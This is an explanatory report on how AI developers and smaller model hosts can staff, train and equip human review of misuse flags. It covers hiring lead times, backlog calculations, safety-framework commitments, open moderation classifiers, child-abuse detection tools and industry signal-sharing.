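Facebook told Barrett that few moderators left but would not give a rate, and he heard that they rarely stayed longer than a year or two. If 15,000 moderators stayed 18 months on average, the vendors would have to hire 10,000 a year, or about 830 a month, to keep the number steady. By comparison, the workforce grew by 550 a month during the expansion. High turnover also means that many moderators are still learning the job.

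Outsourcing gave Facebook less control over its content moderators. In October 2019, Cognizant, a vendor with about 1,000 moderators in Phoenix alone, announced that it would stop moderating content because the work no longer fitted its strategy. Facebook said it would expand another vendor's operation in Texas to compensate, but new staff there would have needed training.

### From reviewers to software

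When the pandemic hit in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent their moderators home. Fearing privacy and security breaches, the companies did not let them review posts there, so software made more of the decisions. All three companies warned that this would lead to more mistakes. Facebook's system for detecting pandemic profiteering flagged volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors and nurses.

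Facebook also assigned the most sensitive material, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorist propaganda, to its own full-time employees. Barrett takes this as a reason to end outsourcing and double the number of moderators. Arun Chandra, the Facebook executive in charge of vendors, replied that outsourcing let the company cover dozens of languages and nearly every time zone. Both arguments have merit, since the companies could hardly have grown so fast without vendors, but Facebook preferred employees for the hardest cases.

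Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further in 2026 by giving AI more of this work and laying off some of the people who had done it. Such cuts save money as long as the kinds of abuse are familiar, but if a new kind appears, the company may have to hire and train people again.

### Roblox in 2026

More recently, the gaming platform Roblox has also used a small core of employees supported by contractors. Head Topics' *Roblox Allowed Users to Recreate Southport Attacker Avatars, Inquiry Told* reports evidence the company gave the Southport Inquiry in November 2026. About 400 of Roblox's 3,000 full-time employees work on its safety team, and thousands of contractors help moderate content. Its 111 million daily users send 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

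If Roblox has 5,000 contractors and each reviews 700 messages a day, roughly Gray's pace, together they would read 3.5 million, or about 0.06% of the total. Doubling the contractors would raise that to only 0.12%, so human review depends almost entirely on which messages the software selects. With just a rudimentary search, the inquiry's staff found users who had named and dressed their characters after the Southport killer and armed them with knives. Roblox admitted that its safeguards had missed them.

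### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI companies also have large queues, and the biggest developers can afford vendors. But Facebook's ratio of reviewers to users is a poor guide to how many reviewers an AI company needs. At that ratio, the service with 1.2 billion users in the earlier example would need 7,500 reviewers. It needed only 232 to handle flags for serious misuse, because software discarded most of the flags first.

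Users and outsiders also help social media companies find abuse. Facebook was receiving more than a million user reports a day during its expansion, and in Myanmar, Stecklow and his colleagues searched for abusive posts and images and found over 1,000. An AI company has to find most abuse on its own, because usually only the user sees a conversation with a model, and someone planning an attack won't report himself. Outsiders also can't easily show the company what it missed.

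Each case can also take much longer to review. Gray could judge an image in under a minute because the harm was visible in the image. If a reviewer has to read 300 exchanges to work out whether a user is building a weapon, the case takes five hours at a minute per exchange. Shorter time targets would be dangerous because a hurried reviewer would see a series of reasonable questions and close the case.

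The Burmese-language expansion is the closest match, since Facebook needed only about 100 people with a scarce skill. An AI company may not need thousands of biologists either, which is encouraging. But tens of millions of people speak Burmese, and a vendor can test an applicant's Burmese in a few minutes. Far fewer people can tell whether a change to a virus would make it more dangerous, and only another expert can check their answers. An error rate of one in ten would also be much harder to accept in weapons cases than in decisions about nudity.

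AI companies could still expand some enforcement work as quickly as social media companies did. Vendors could probably add people within weeks to review spam and fake accounts, compare identity documents, hear simple appeals and label ordinary examples for classifiers. They could also supply speakers of many languages to read threats of violence, as long as an experienced employee decides whether to call the police. All of these workers would need secure offices, because users' conversations with AI models are more private than most Facebook posts.

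Eighty hours of instruction can't prepare a contractor to work on biological and cyber cases, organised groups or rules for new hazards, so this work would grow more slowly. High turnover among contractors is another reason not to give them the most hazardous files.

Even if few cases need a specialist, those cases could determine how fast the whole operation grows. In the earlier example, a new model added 22,260 cases a week. Suppose one in 20 needs a specialist for five hours and the rest take a generalist 15 minutes each. At the same working hours and pace as before, the company would need about 220 more generalists, whom a vendor might supply, and 232 more specialists. If only one case in 200 needed a specialist, the company would need about 23 more specialists. A developer planning for a launch should therefore estimate the share of cases that need a specialist as carefully as the total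 number of flags.

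## How long it takes to hire and train investigators

If one new case in 20 needs a specialist, the service in the running example has to find about 220 generalists and 232 specialists. The generalists could be working within a few months, but many of the specialists probably could not, mainly because they take longer to find.

The lead time for a new investigator has six stages. Managers approve the budget, recruiters find someone, and the new hire serves a notice period at their old job. The company then vets them, trains them, and checks their decisions on real cases until they can work alone.

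### What the job notices show

Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse in July 2026, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). One notice from that month, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), offers $285,000 to $330,000 a year and lists experience in cybersecurity, in reviewing content or investigating abuse at high volume, and in analysing data with code. If, for example, one security specialist in 20 has also done review work, asking for both would exclude 95% of them. Anthropic invites people who lack some of the qualifications to apply, but they would need more training.

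The biology roles also combine two backgrounds. Anthropic wanted an analyst of biological harms to have a trust-and-safety background as well as a degree or experience in biology. In its job notice *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, Anthropic sought someone to investigate chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives cases, preferably with deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence.

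Anthropic began advertising for a *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* around mid-January 2026, and Built In still listed the job in mid-June. Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* job was also on a job board in January, and the company was advertising the same title in early June. But these dates don't show how long either post took to fill. Anthropic may have hired someone in February and kept looking for more people, or it may have hired nobody.

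Anthropic published its cyber enforcement listing on 10 July and updated it on 21 August. It updated its listings for *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) within about a second of that update, so this was probably a bulk edit. The dates therefore suggest only that Anthropic was still advertising all three jobs after about six weeks.

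### Recruitment times in cybersecurity

Ordinary cybersecurity employers provide better data, though their jobs differ from those at AI developers. *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), by the training organisation SANS, surveyed 947 people about how long their employers usually take to fill a security job, from posting it to hiring someone.

| Experience required | Up to 3 months | 3–6 months | Over 6 months | Had not hired at this level |
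|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry (0–2 years) | 63% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| Junior (2–5 years) | 43% | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Mid-level (5–10 years) | 22% | 36% | 33% | 9% |
| Senior (10–15 years) | 14% | 19% | 55% | 11% |
| Expert (over 15 years) | 13% | 12% | 52% | 23% |

Searches look even longer when employers that had not hired at a given level are excluded. Among the rest, about 62% took more than six months to fill a senior job, and about half took more than a year to find an expert.

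ISC2's *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025) similarly found that 61% of the 929 hiring managers surveyed filled entry-level jobs within three months. ISACA (2025), a professional association, found less difference between levels, with 38% of respondents saying entry-level hiring took three to six months and 39% saying the same for all other levels. ISACA grouped all jobs above entry level together, which may have hidden the long searches for senior people.

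Paying $300,000 probably helps an AI developer hire faster than a hospital or a local bank, but the developer also wants a rarer mix of skills, so its searches could take more or less time overall.

### A range for each stage

The table gives ranges in weeks. Figures marked "survey" come from cybersecurity employers in other industries, and the one marked "Facebook" is based on the 80 hours of instruction its new moderators received. The rest, including every figure for biology, are planning assumptions with no published data behind them.

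| Stage | General reviewer | Junior cyber hire | Experienced cyber investigator | Biology specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Recruitment | 4–8 | 4–13 (survey) | 26–52 (survey) | 13–39 |
| Notice period | 0–2 | 0–4 | 2–12 | 4–13 |
| Vetting | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Training | 2 (Facebook) | 17–39, with supervised work (survey) | 6–12, with supervised work | 8–16, with supervised work |
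| Supervised work | 2–4 | Included above | Included above | Included above |
| Total without overlap | 10–23 | 23–64 | 36–84 | 27–76 |

Some surveyed employers may have counted the notice period as part of recruitment, which would make the cyber totals slightly too high. Vetting here means a private background check, not a government clearance, which can take much longer.

Hiring juniors saves months of searching, but training them takes up much of the time saved. A company could also retrain its own staff, who need no notice period and have already passed a background check. In ISACA's survey, 46% of respondents said that more than half of their security staff had come from other fields, yet only 29% of enterprises were training non-security staff for security jobs, down from 41% a year earlier. An AI company could plausibly turn a good general reviewer into a junior cyber investigator within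 a year, but it couldn't turn one into a virologist.

### Which stages can overlap

Hiring and training a general reviewer might take 16 weeks, with six for recruitment and two for each of the other stages. The company can cut this to 12 weeks by vetting the person during their notice period, which saves two weeks, and by having managers approve a reserve of posts in advance, which saves another two.

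The same changes help much less when hiring an experienced cyber investigator. Suppose approval takes two weeks, recruitment 34, notice six, vetting two, and training with supervised work eight. That totals 52 weeks, so saving four still leaves 48. To shorten the search, the company has to pay more, accept less experience or start looking earlier.

Staff can prepare practice cases and guidelines while recruiters look for candidates. New hires can start on spam cases before the company has finished vetting them for more hazardous files. Supervised work already overlaps with normal work because new hires clear real cases, though slowly.

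### Training newcomers

A general reviewer has to learn the guideline and apply it the way colleagues do. They can practise on closed cases in a copy of the review system, then compare their decisions with the original ones. Once they agree with experienced reviewers often enough, they can move to live cases. A colleague might check every decision in the new reviewer's first 100 live cases and one in ten after that.

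A cyber investigator needs longer exercises. A trainer could give a newcomer the records of a closed investigation without its conclusions and ask them to find the linked accounts, say who was probably behind them and recommend whom to ban. The trainer could then compare the newcomer's answers with the original file to see which connections they missed and which they made on too little evidence.

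Newly hired biologists know the science but may never have investigated abuse. They have to learn how to search account records, what evidence justifies a ban and when to stop reading hazardous material. Invented or redacted cases are safer for training than unredacted ones, because some trainees will leave or fail vetting.

In an ISC2 survey, 56% of hiring managers said entry-level security staff need four to nine months before they can handle tasks independently. The managers rated mentoring among the best ways to train these staff, but half of their organisations did not offer it. The reasons included a lack of people able or willing to mentor (36%) and security teams that were too busy (32%). In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of respondents named workload as an obstacle to training. A company that hires because its staff are overwhelmed will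 also have trouble finding time to train the people it hires.

In a hypothetical team of ten investigators, each spends 24 hours a week on cases, or 240 hours in all. The company hires ten more, and each newcomer takes up six hours a week of a colleague's time. This leaves the experienced staff 180 hours for cases, so the team's output at first falls by a quarter. When the newcomers reach 30% of an experienced investigator's pace, they add the equivalent of 72 hours. The total is then 252 hours, 5% more than before, while the company pays about twice as much in salaries.

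The number of trainers also limits growth. If each investigator can train one newcomer at a time and training takes six months, a team of ten can grow to at most 20 people after six months and 40 after a year, however many apply. The team may also need a manager before it can start growing. In July 2026, the Effective Altruism job board listed a job building and managing a team to investigate AI misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

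Cybersecurity employers may also train fewer people for AI companies to hire later. SANS found that AI is changing or shrinking the jobs of security analysts and threat intelligence analysts, where many investigators trained.

### How long the backlog lasts

In the earlier example, a new model brought 44,520 cases a week, and the backlog grew by 16,680 a week even with all 232 reviewers at full capacity. If the company starts hiring on launch day and takes 16 weeks to hire and train new staff, the backlog reaches 266,880 cases before they are ready.

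Doubling the staff to 464 raises capacity to 55,680 cases a week, which is 11,160 more than arrive. The recovery time is

recovery = lead time × (arrivals − old capacity) / (new capacity − arrivals)

With these numbers, recovery takes 16 × 16,680 / 11,160, or about 24 weeks. The queue returns to normal 40 weeks after the launch, and all 464 reviewers have to work at full capacity until then. Each week of lead time adds about a week and a half of recovery. Cutting the lead time to 12 weeks limits the backlog to 200,160 and the recovery to 18 weeks, so the queue returns to normal ten weeks sooner.

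If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, someone flagged around week ten waits the longest, about six weeks. Under a 30-day deletion period, the surrounding history would be gone before a reviewer reached the case.

The calculation assumes that newcomers work at full speed from week 17, but the backlog would keep growing until they reached 60% of full speed. If they worked at half speed for eight weeks, the backlog would rise to 288,960, and recovery would take 34 weeks instead of 24. With about 557 fully trained reviewers instead of 464, the company would clear the original backlog in 12 weeks, but it would then have more reviewers than it needs, so temporary staff would make sense for some of that work.

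### Hiring time and capability growth

OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named its first Critical model on 1 September. If it had started hiring in early February, the ranges above suggest that general reviewers and some junior cyber hires would have been ready before September, and experienced investigators in mid-October at the earliest. OpenAI may have started sooner. The 27 days between its public warning and the release would have been too short to hire and train general reviewers, even at the fastest pace in those ranges.

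The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months.

At the faster rate, task length grows by about 70% during a 16-week lead time and almost sixfold during a year-long one. At the slower rate, it grows by about 40% and nearly threefold. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

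The trend is a rough guide to danger and an even rougher guide to staffing needs. AISI used a narrow set of tasks and, for most of them, estimated rather than measured how long a human would take. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per task, so the results understate what recent models can do. AISI does not present the curve as a forecast, and it says the results don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

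Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not predict the number of cases. A model that can work alone for twice as long might attract many more attackers, or let the same attackers do more damage with fewer messages. The comparison still shows that a staffing plan based on last year's models could be badly out of date by the time the new investigators start.

Planning around launch dates may not be enough either. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability can happen without a new model release.

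### Hiring before the threshold

A developer can start hiring when it forecasts that a model will cross a capability threshold, instead of waiting for test results. It then risks paying people for work that doesn't arrive. Hiring early makes financial sense when

q × D > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that the model crosses the threshold in the forecast period, D is the cost of being unprepared, and C is the cost of a false alarm. Twenty investigators at $300,000 each cost $6 million a year in salaries. If being unprepared would delay a release by 20 weeks, at a hypothetical $10 million a week, the company should hire early if q is above about 3%. If the company would release the model unprepared instead, D includes the harm to victims, and the case for hiring early could be stronger.

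A false alarm has downsides besides the cost of salaries. Axios writes that talent is moving to private companies instead of government, so a biologist who sits idle at an AI developer might otherwise have worked in public health or biodefence. Every extra reviewer with access to hazardous files adds some insider risk. If the developer lays people off after a false alarm, good candidates may hesitate the next time it recruits.

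Hiring investigators too early wastes less if their jobs are flexible. Anthropic tells applicants for its cyber enforcement job that the role may later expand to other areas of enforcement. A cyber investigator hired too early can work on the many existing cases of ransomware and stolen accounts. A virologist is harder to keep busy, so a company might employ only a few full time and pay several academics to be available.

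A company also can't tell from forecasts of a model's abilities alone which skills to hire for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. A company may correctly predict a jump in cyber ability and hire malware analysts, then find that it needs people who understand industrial control systems.

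An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts to test its systems and strengthen its defences "before a model ever goes live". This is weaker evidence that it hires reviewers early, because a few experts can test a model without being able to handle the cases that follow its release. Anthropic published the cyber enforcement job notice a month after it began requiring 30-day retention for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But it already employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, so it may have been replacing someone or adding to a team that was large enough at first.

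### Delaying release until staff are ready

A developer that hires too late can still delay releasing the model. This prevents the backlog, but it also keeps the model from defenders and researchers, and attackers may use a competitor's model in the meantime.

A partial release is often a reasonable compromise. In the example, giving the new model to everyone adds 22,260 cases a week. Giving it to a quarter of users would add about 5,565, bringing the weekly total to 27,825. The existing 232 reviewers could barely clear that at full capacity, and the company could admit more users as new staff finish training. But attackers have more reason than most people to seek early access, so the first quarter of users might produce more than a quarter of the cases. Admitting established customers first would reduce this risk.

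The company also needs to decide in advance what "ready" means, because managers will want to launch once the model is finished. To test readiness, staff could put realistic fake cases into the queue without warning the reviewers, then measure how long urgent cases wait and how many cases the reviewers get right.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Such a condition would fit naturally in developers' safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues' summary of these frameworks lists no staffing levels or review deadlines, although an individual framework could contain a commitment that the summary leaves out.

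*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

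Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. This can work for software that engineers can write in a few weeks. A company that takes the same approach to staffing starts hiring when the model is already close to release, and may not have experienced investigators for another year.

The scores cover published commitments, so a company may have detailed staffing plans that it keeps private. The law may also discourage precise promises. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to employ 50 trained investigators could break that promise if three resign in the same month.

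Committing to a response time would be more useful than committing to a headcount, because a company could reach the headcount by hiring people it has not yet trained. For example, it could commit to having a qualified person open 95% of the most urgent flags within four hours, and to limiting access to the model whenever it misses that target two weeks in a row. The company could meet the target with better software, more staff or fewer users, and an auditor could check the result using the timestamps in the review queue.

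## Vendors and shared tools for smaller providers

A company with 20 employees could not keep such a promise alone, because keeping one qualified person on duty day and night takes about six people. Suppose such a company runs an open-weight model on rented servers and sells access to 200,000 weekly users through a website where they can also upload images. At the rates in the earlier detection example, about two users attempt serious misuse each week, and the classifier wrongly flags about 200 others. At 15 minutes per flag, two reviewers could handle the work, but they could not cover the nights, and neither is likely to know both malware and virology.

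A smaller provider can buy routine review, overnight cover and a few hours of an expert's time. It can get classifiers, fingerprints of known illegal images and case-management software from shared projects, often for free. It has to keep its rules, user records and final decisions on whom to ban or report in-house. A contractor can prepare a child-abuse report, but US law requires the provider to send it.

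### Who can ban a user of an open-weight model

A developer that runs its own model can enforce its rules even on other companies' customers, because every request passes through its service. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), when someone tries to make child sexual abuse material through an app built on its models, OpenAI tells the app's maker and gives it a chance to ban the user. If the abuse continues, OpenAI bans the app's maker.

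A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control over the copies. When a small company runs a copy on rented servers, its users send their prompts there, so the developer doesn't receive them and has no accounts to close. The developer's licence may prohibit certain uses, but suing a company that breaks it doesn't switch off the company's copy. Withdrawing the download stops only people who haven't copied the model yet.

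The small company can do most of what a large provider does. It can log and filter requests, rate-limit or close accounts, check identities and replace the model with a safer version. If it also sells access to app makers, it can ask them to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user, as OpenAI does, so that it can block one person instead of a whole app. The server host usually can't read the conversations, and shutting down the servers would cut off all 200,000 of the company's users.

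Banned users can move to another company that hosts the same model, or run it themselves, perhaps after removing its refusal training. The ban still hinders them somewhat if the model needs expensive hardware, but has almost no effect if it runs on a laptop. A host that can't monitor a particularly dangerous model could reasonably decline to offer it, though that would not stop anyone from downloading it.

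### Open classifiers and hosted moderation

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight model for classifying content. It takes a written policy and a message, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Staff could paste in the network rule and its four labelled examples from earlier, and change the rule later without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better. It therefore makes sense to screen all messages with a smaller classifier and use gpt-oss-safeguard only on those it flags.

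Meta's Llama Guard, also open-weight, comes with a fixed list of hazards, including weapons that could cause mass casualties. It labels a message safe or unsafe and gives the codes of any hazards it detects. The fixed list makes it easier to set up, but Meta acknowledges that users may be able to trick it. In 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, who were building a competing tool, found that the first two versions did much worse on disguised harmful requests than on plain ones. Later versions may be better, but a provider should test them on disguised requests too.

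OpenAI also hosts a moderation service that accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm and harassment. The service is free within certain rate limits, but the small company has to send its users' messages to OpenAI.

OpenAI's moderation scores are easy to misread. Several categories, including "illicit" (instructions on committing illegal acts), cover only text, so a photograph sent without text scores 0 in them whatever it shows. A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject. When OpenAI's own models send an answer to the user piece by piece, the score arrives only after the full answer is ready, too late to block it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model, so a company that bans or restricts users above a certain score may have to adjust its cut-off.

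No category is specific to biology or hacking. "Illicit" might catch a request for ransomware, but a question about changing a viral protein doesn't mention an illegal act, and neither did the network intruder's question about a login system. A low score is therefore weak evidence that either question is harmless. Llama Guard's weapons category and a custom biology rule in gpt-oss-safeguard do cover biology, but the model still has to identify which step in an experiment is dangerous.

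More training examples can improve a classifier. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier moderation model's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The score combines precision with the share of harmful content caught. A small company is unlikely to obtain thousands of realistic examples of weapons work, and it would have to guard any it obtained.

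It could instead pay a biologist to write 50 worrying requests and 50 harmless ones that sound similar. If the classifier caught 45 of the worrying ones, its true detection rate on such requests could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. That range is too wide to justify automatic bans, but the test would reveal a classifier that misses half of the worrying requests.

| Tool or service | Input | Output | Main cost | Biology and hacking |
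|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written policy and a message | Decision with reasoning | Servers | Depends on the policy and the model's knowledge |
| Llama Guard | Message or conversation | Safe or unsafe, with hazard codes | Servers | Weapons category, little on hacking |
| OpenAI moderation | Text or images | Scores in 13 categories | Free within limits | No specific category |
| Coop | Flags and the related content | Decisions, records and reports | Servers and engineers' time | Depends on the connected classifiers |
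| Outsourced review | Flagged cases | A person's decision | Vendor's fee | Needs specialists |

### Case-management software and outsourced review

Coop, the fourth entry in the table, is a free review system from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open safety software. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists Coop's features, which include review queues, enforcement rules, appeals and built-in reporting to NCMEC. A provider that uses Coop runs it on its own servers, so case files can stay there, but the provider's engineers have to install and maintain the software. ROOST also offers Osprey, a rules engine that began at Discord and can act on patterns of account activity.

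ROOST writes that thousands of providers registered to report child abuse under-report it or never report it, and attributes this to a lack of tools. That is probably part of the reason, but a provider that doesn't look for abuse also avoids the work of reviewing and reporting it, and free software won't remove that incentive.

Outsourcing firms mainly help small providers maintain round-the-clock coverage. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, staffing one seat 24 hours a day costs $6,720 a week. If ten small providers share the seat, each pays $672. This works as long as their emergencies come at different times. A new jailbreak for a popular open-weight model could affect all ten on the same night if they all run it.

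The contract should specify how quickly someone at the vendor must open an urgent flag, and what happens when several clients need help at once. The company should also send the vendor realistic fake cases at night to check that it responds in time. Besides the usual access limits, contractors need a short guideline, since someone reviewing for ten clients has ten sets of rules to remember. Few vendors will have a virologist on shift, so the company would do better to retain an academic for rare biology cases.

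### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

Hash-matching can find only images that someone has already identified, so it misses newly made ones. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool to detect abuse material. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, explains that the tool examines what an image shows, assigns it a risk score, and gives a separate signal for material that AI may have generated. OpenAI built the tool with help from NCMEC and offers it free to vetted organisations.

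According to Kumari, OpenAI's early internal evaluations found that the classifier could cut the images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the company's existing system. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, says that this is an estimate from user-uploaded images and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

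These figures are consistent. Suppose the old system flags 1,000 images, of which 200 show abuse. If the new system flags 48% fewer images but still catches the same 200, reviewers open 520, and the share that show abuse rises from 20% to 38%. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48% as a cut in false flags alone. In this example, that would leave 616 images and raise the share to only 32%, so a cut in all flags fits the figures better unless nearly all the old system's flags were false.

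The small company should not expect to halve its own review work. OpenAI compared the classifier with a system it already had, but a company that uses only hash-matching would gain a new review queue. ROOST also notes that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

Early users got different results, partly because they measured different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

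The classifier also misses abuse of Black children far more often than abuse of other children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share. They don't know whether competing classifiers do better, because those developers publish no comparable results. Although one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the launch, they criticise this gap plainly. According to ROOST, the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

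Publishing such weaknesses helps buyers. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. In this example, the small company could set a lower cut-off to miss fewer images, and plan for the extra review.

To get access to the classifier, an organisation needs a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that does both. The organisation still needs trained reviewers, since UA.News reports that OpenAI won't give the classifier to individual developers without training in this kind of review. Large developers also use shared tools. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed among its defences a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and blocklists from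 the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity.

### Sharing signals between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Only companies that develop advanced models can join, which excludes the small host. The host may therefore never learn about a jailbreak that members have already discussed, even if it works on the model the host serves.

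Child-safety programmes are easier for small companies to join. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Pathways, a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Pathways is open to companies of any size. Eligible companies can apply through Pathways to use PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching technology. They also need a list of known images to match against, which NCMEC can supply. The Internet Watch Foundation offers eligible small businesses a simpler service called Image Intercept.

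The Tech Coalition also runs Lantern, which lets participating companies share signals about suspected child exploitation, such as usernames and email addresses. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has begun taking part. Companies have to apply to join, and a signal from Lantern is a lead to investigate, not proof.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism lets its members share fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos. Applicants have to meet its standards on rules, transparency and human rights. Tech Against Terrorism gives smaller platforms advice and alerts. Fingerprints help with uploads but are little use against a model's answers, because the model usually writes new text each time.

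Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose one company wrongly links an email address to child abuse and shares that signal, and nine others ban the owner without checking. If they then report their bans, the first company seems to have nine confirmations, though all of them result from its own error. Companies should therefore record the original source of each signal and look for their own evidence before banning anyone. They also need a way to withdraw a signal after a successful appeal.

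Companies often hash email addresses before sharing them, but this gives only limited privacy because anyone who already has an address can compute the same hash and check whether its owner is on the list. Rivals that agree on whom to refuse could also unfairly exclude a customer, which raises competition law concerns. Companies are safer if they share evidence of abuse and each decides independently whom to refuse, without exchanging prices or general customer lists.

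### An urgent case at night

The small company could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Rules and user records | One employee, with a lawyer's help |
| First screening | Llama Guard and hash-matching |
| Closer reading of flags | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Ordinary review, day and night | Vendor |
| Bans in difficult cases, and appeals | Two trained employees |
| Child-abuse reports | Vendor prepares them, trained employee checks and sends them |
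| Biology and advanced hacking cases | Experts on retainer |
| Urgent decisions at night | Four employees, each on call one week in four |

Suppose a user writes at 3 a.m. that he will attack a named clinic when it opens at eight, and describes his gun. The classifier marks the message as urgent. The vendor's reviewer opens it by 3:10, reads his recent conversations, suspends the account, preserves the records, and then phones the employee on call.

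That employee decides whether to call the police, using criteria the company wrote in advance. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the reviewer phones a second employee. If the second employee doesn't answer by 3:30, the contract authorises the vendor's shift manager to call the police. A lawyer should approve that clause beforehand, because the manager would be disclosing another company's user data. In the worst case, the police hear about the threat four and a half hours before the clinic opens.

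Other urgent cases need a different first step. If someone seems to be using the model to attack a hospital's network, the reviewer should immediately suspend the account and disable its keys, and the employee on call should warn the hospital. In an unclear biology case, the reviewer can suspend the account and wait until the retained biologist is awake to assess it, since laboratory work usually takes weeks. A company that can't afford night cover could switch off image uploads and new sign-ups when its staff go home, but existing users could still send threats overnight.
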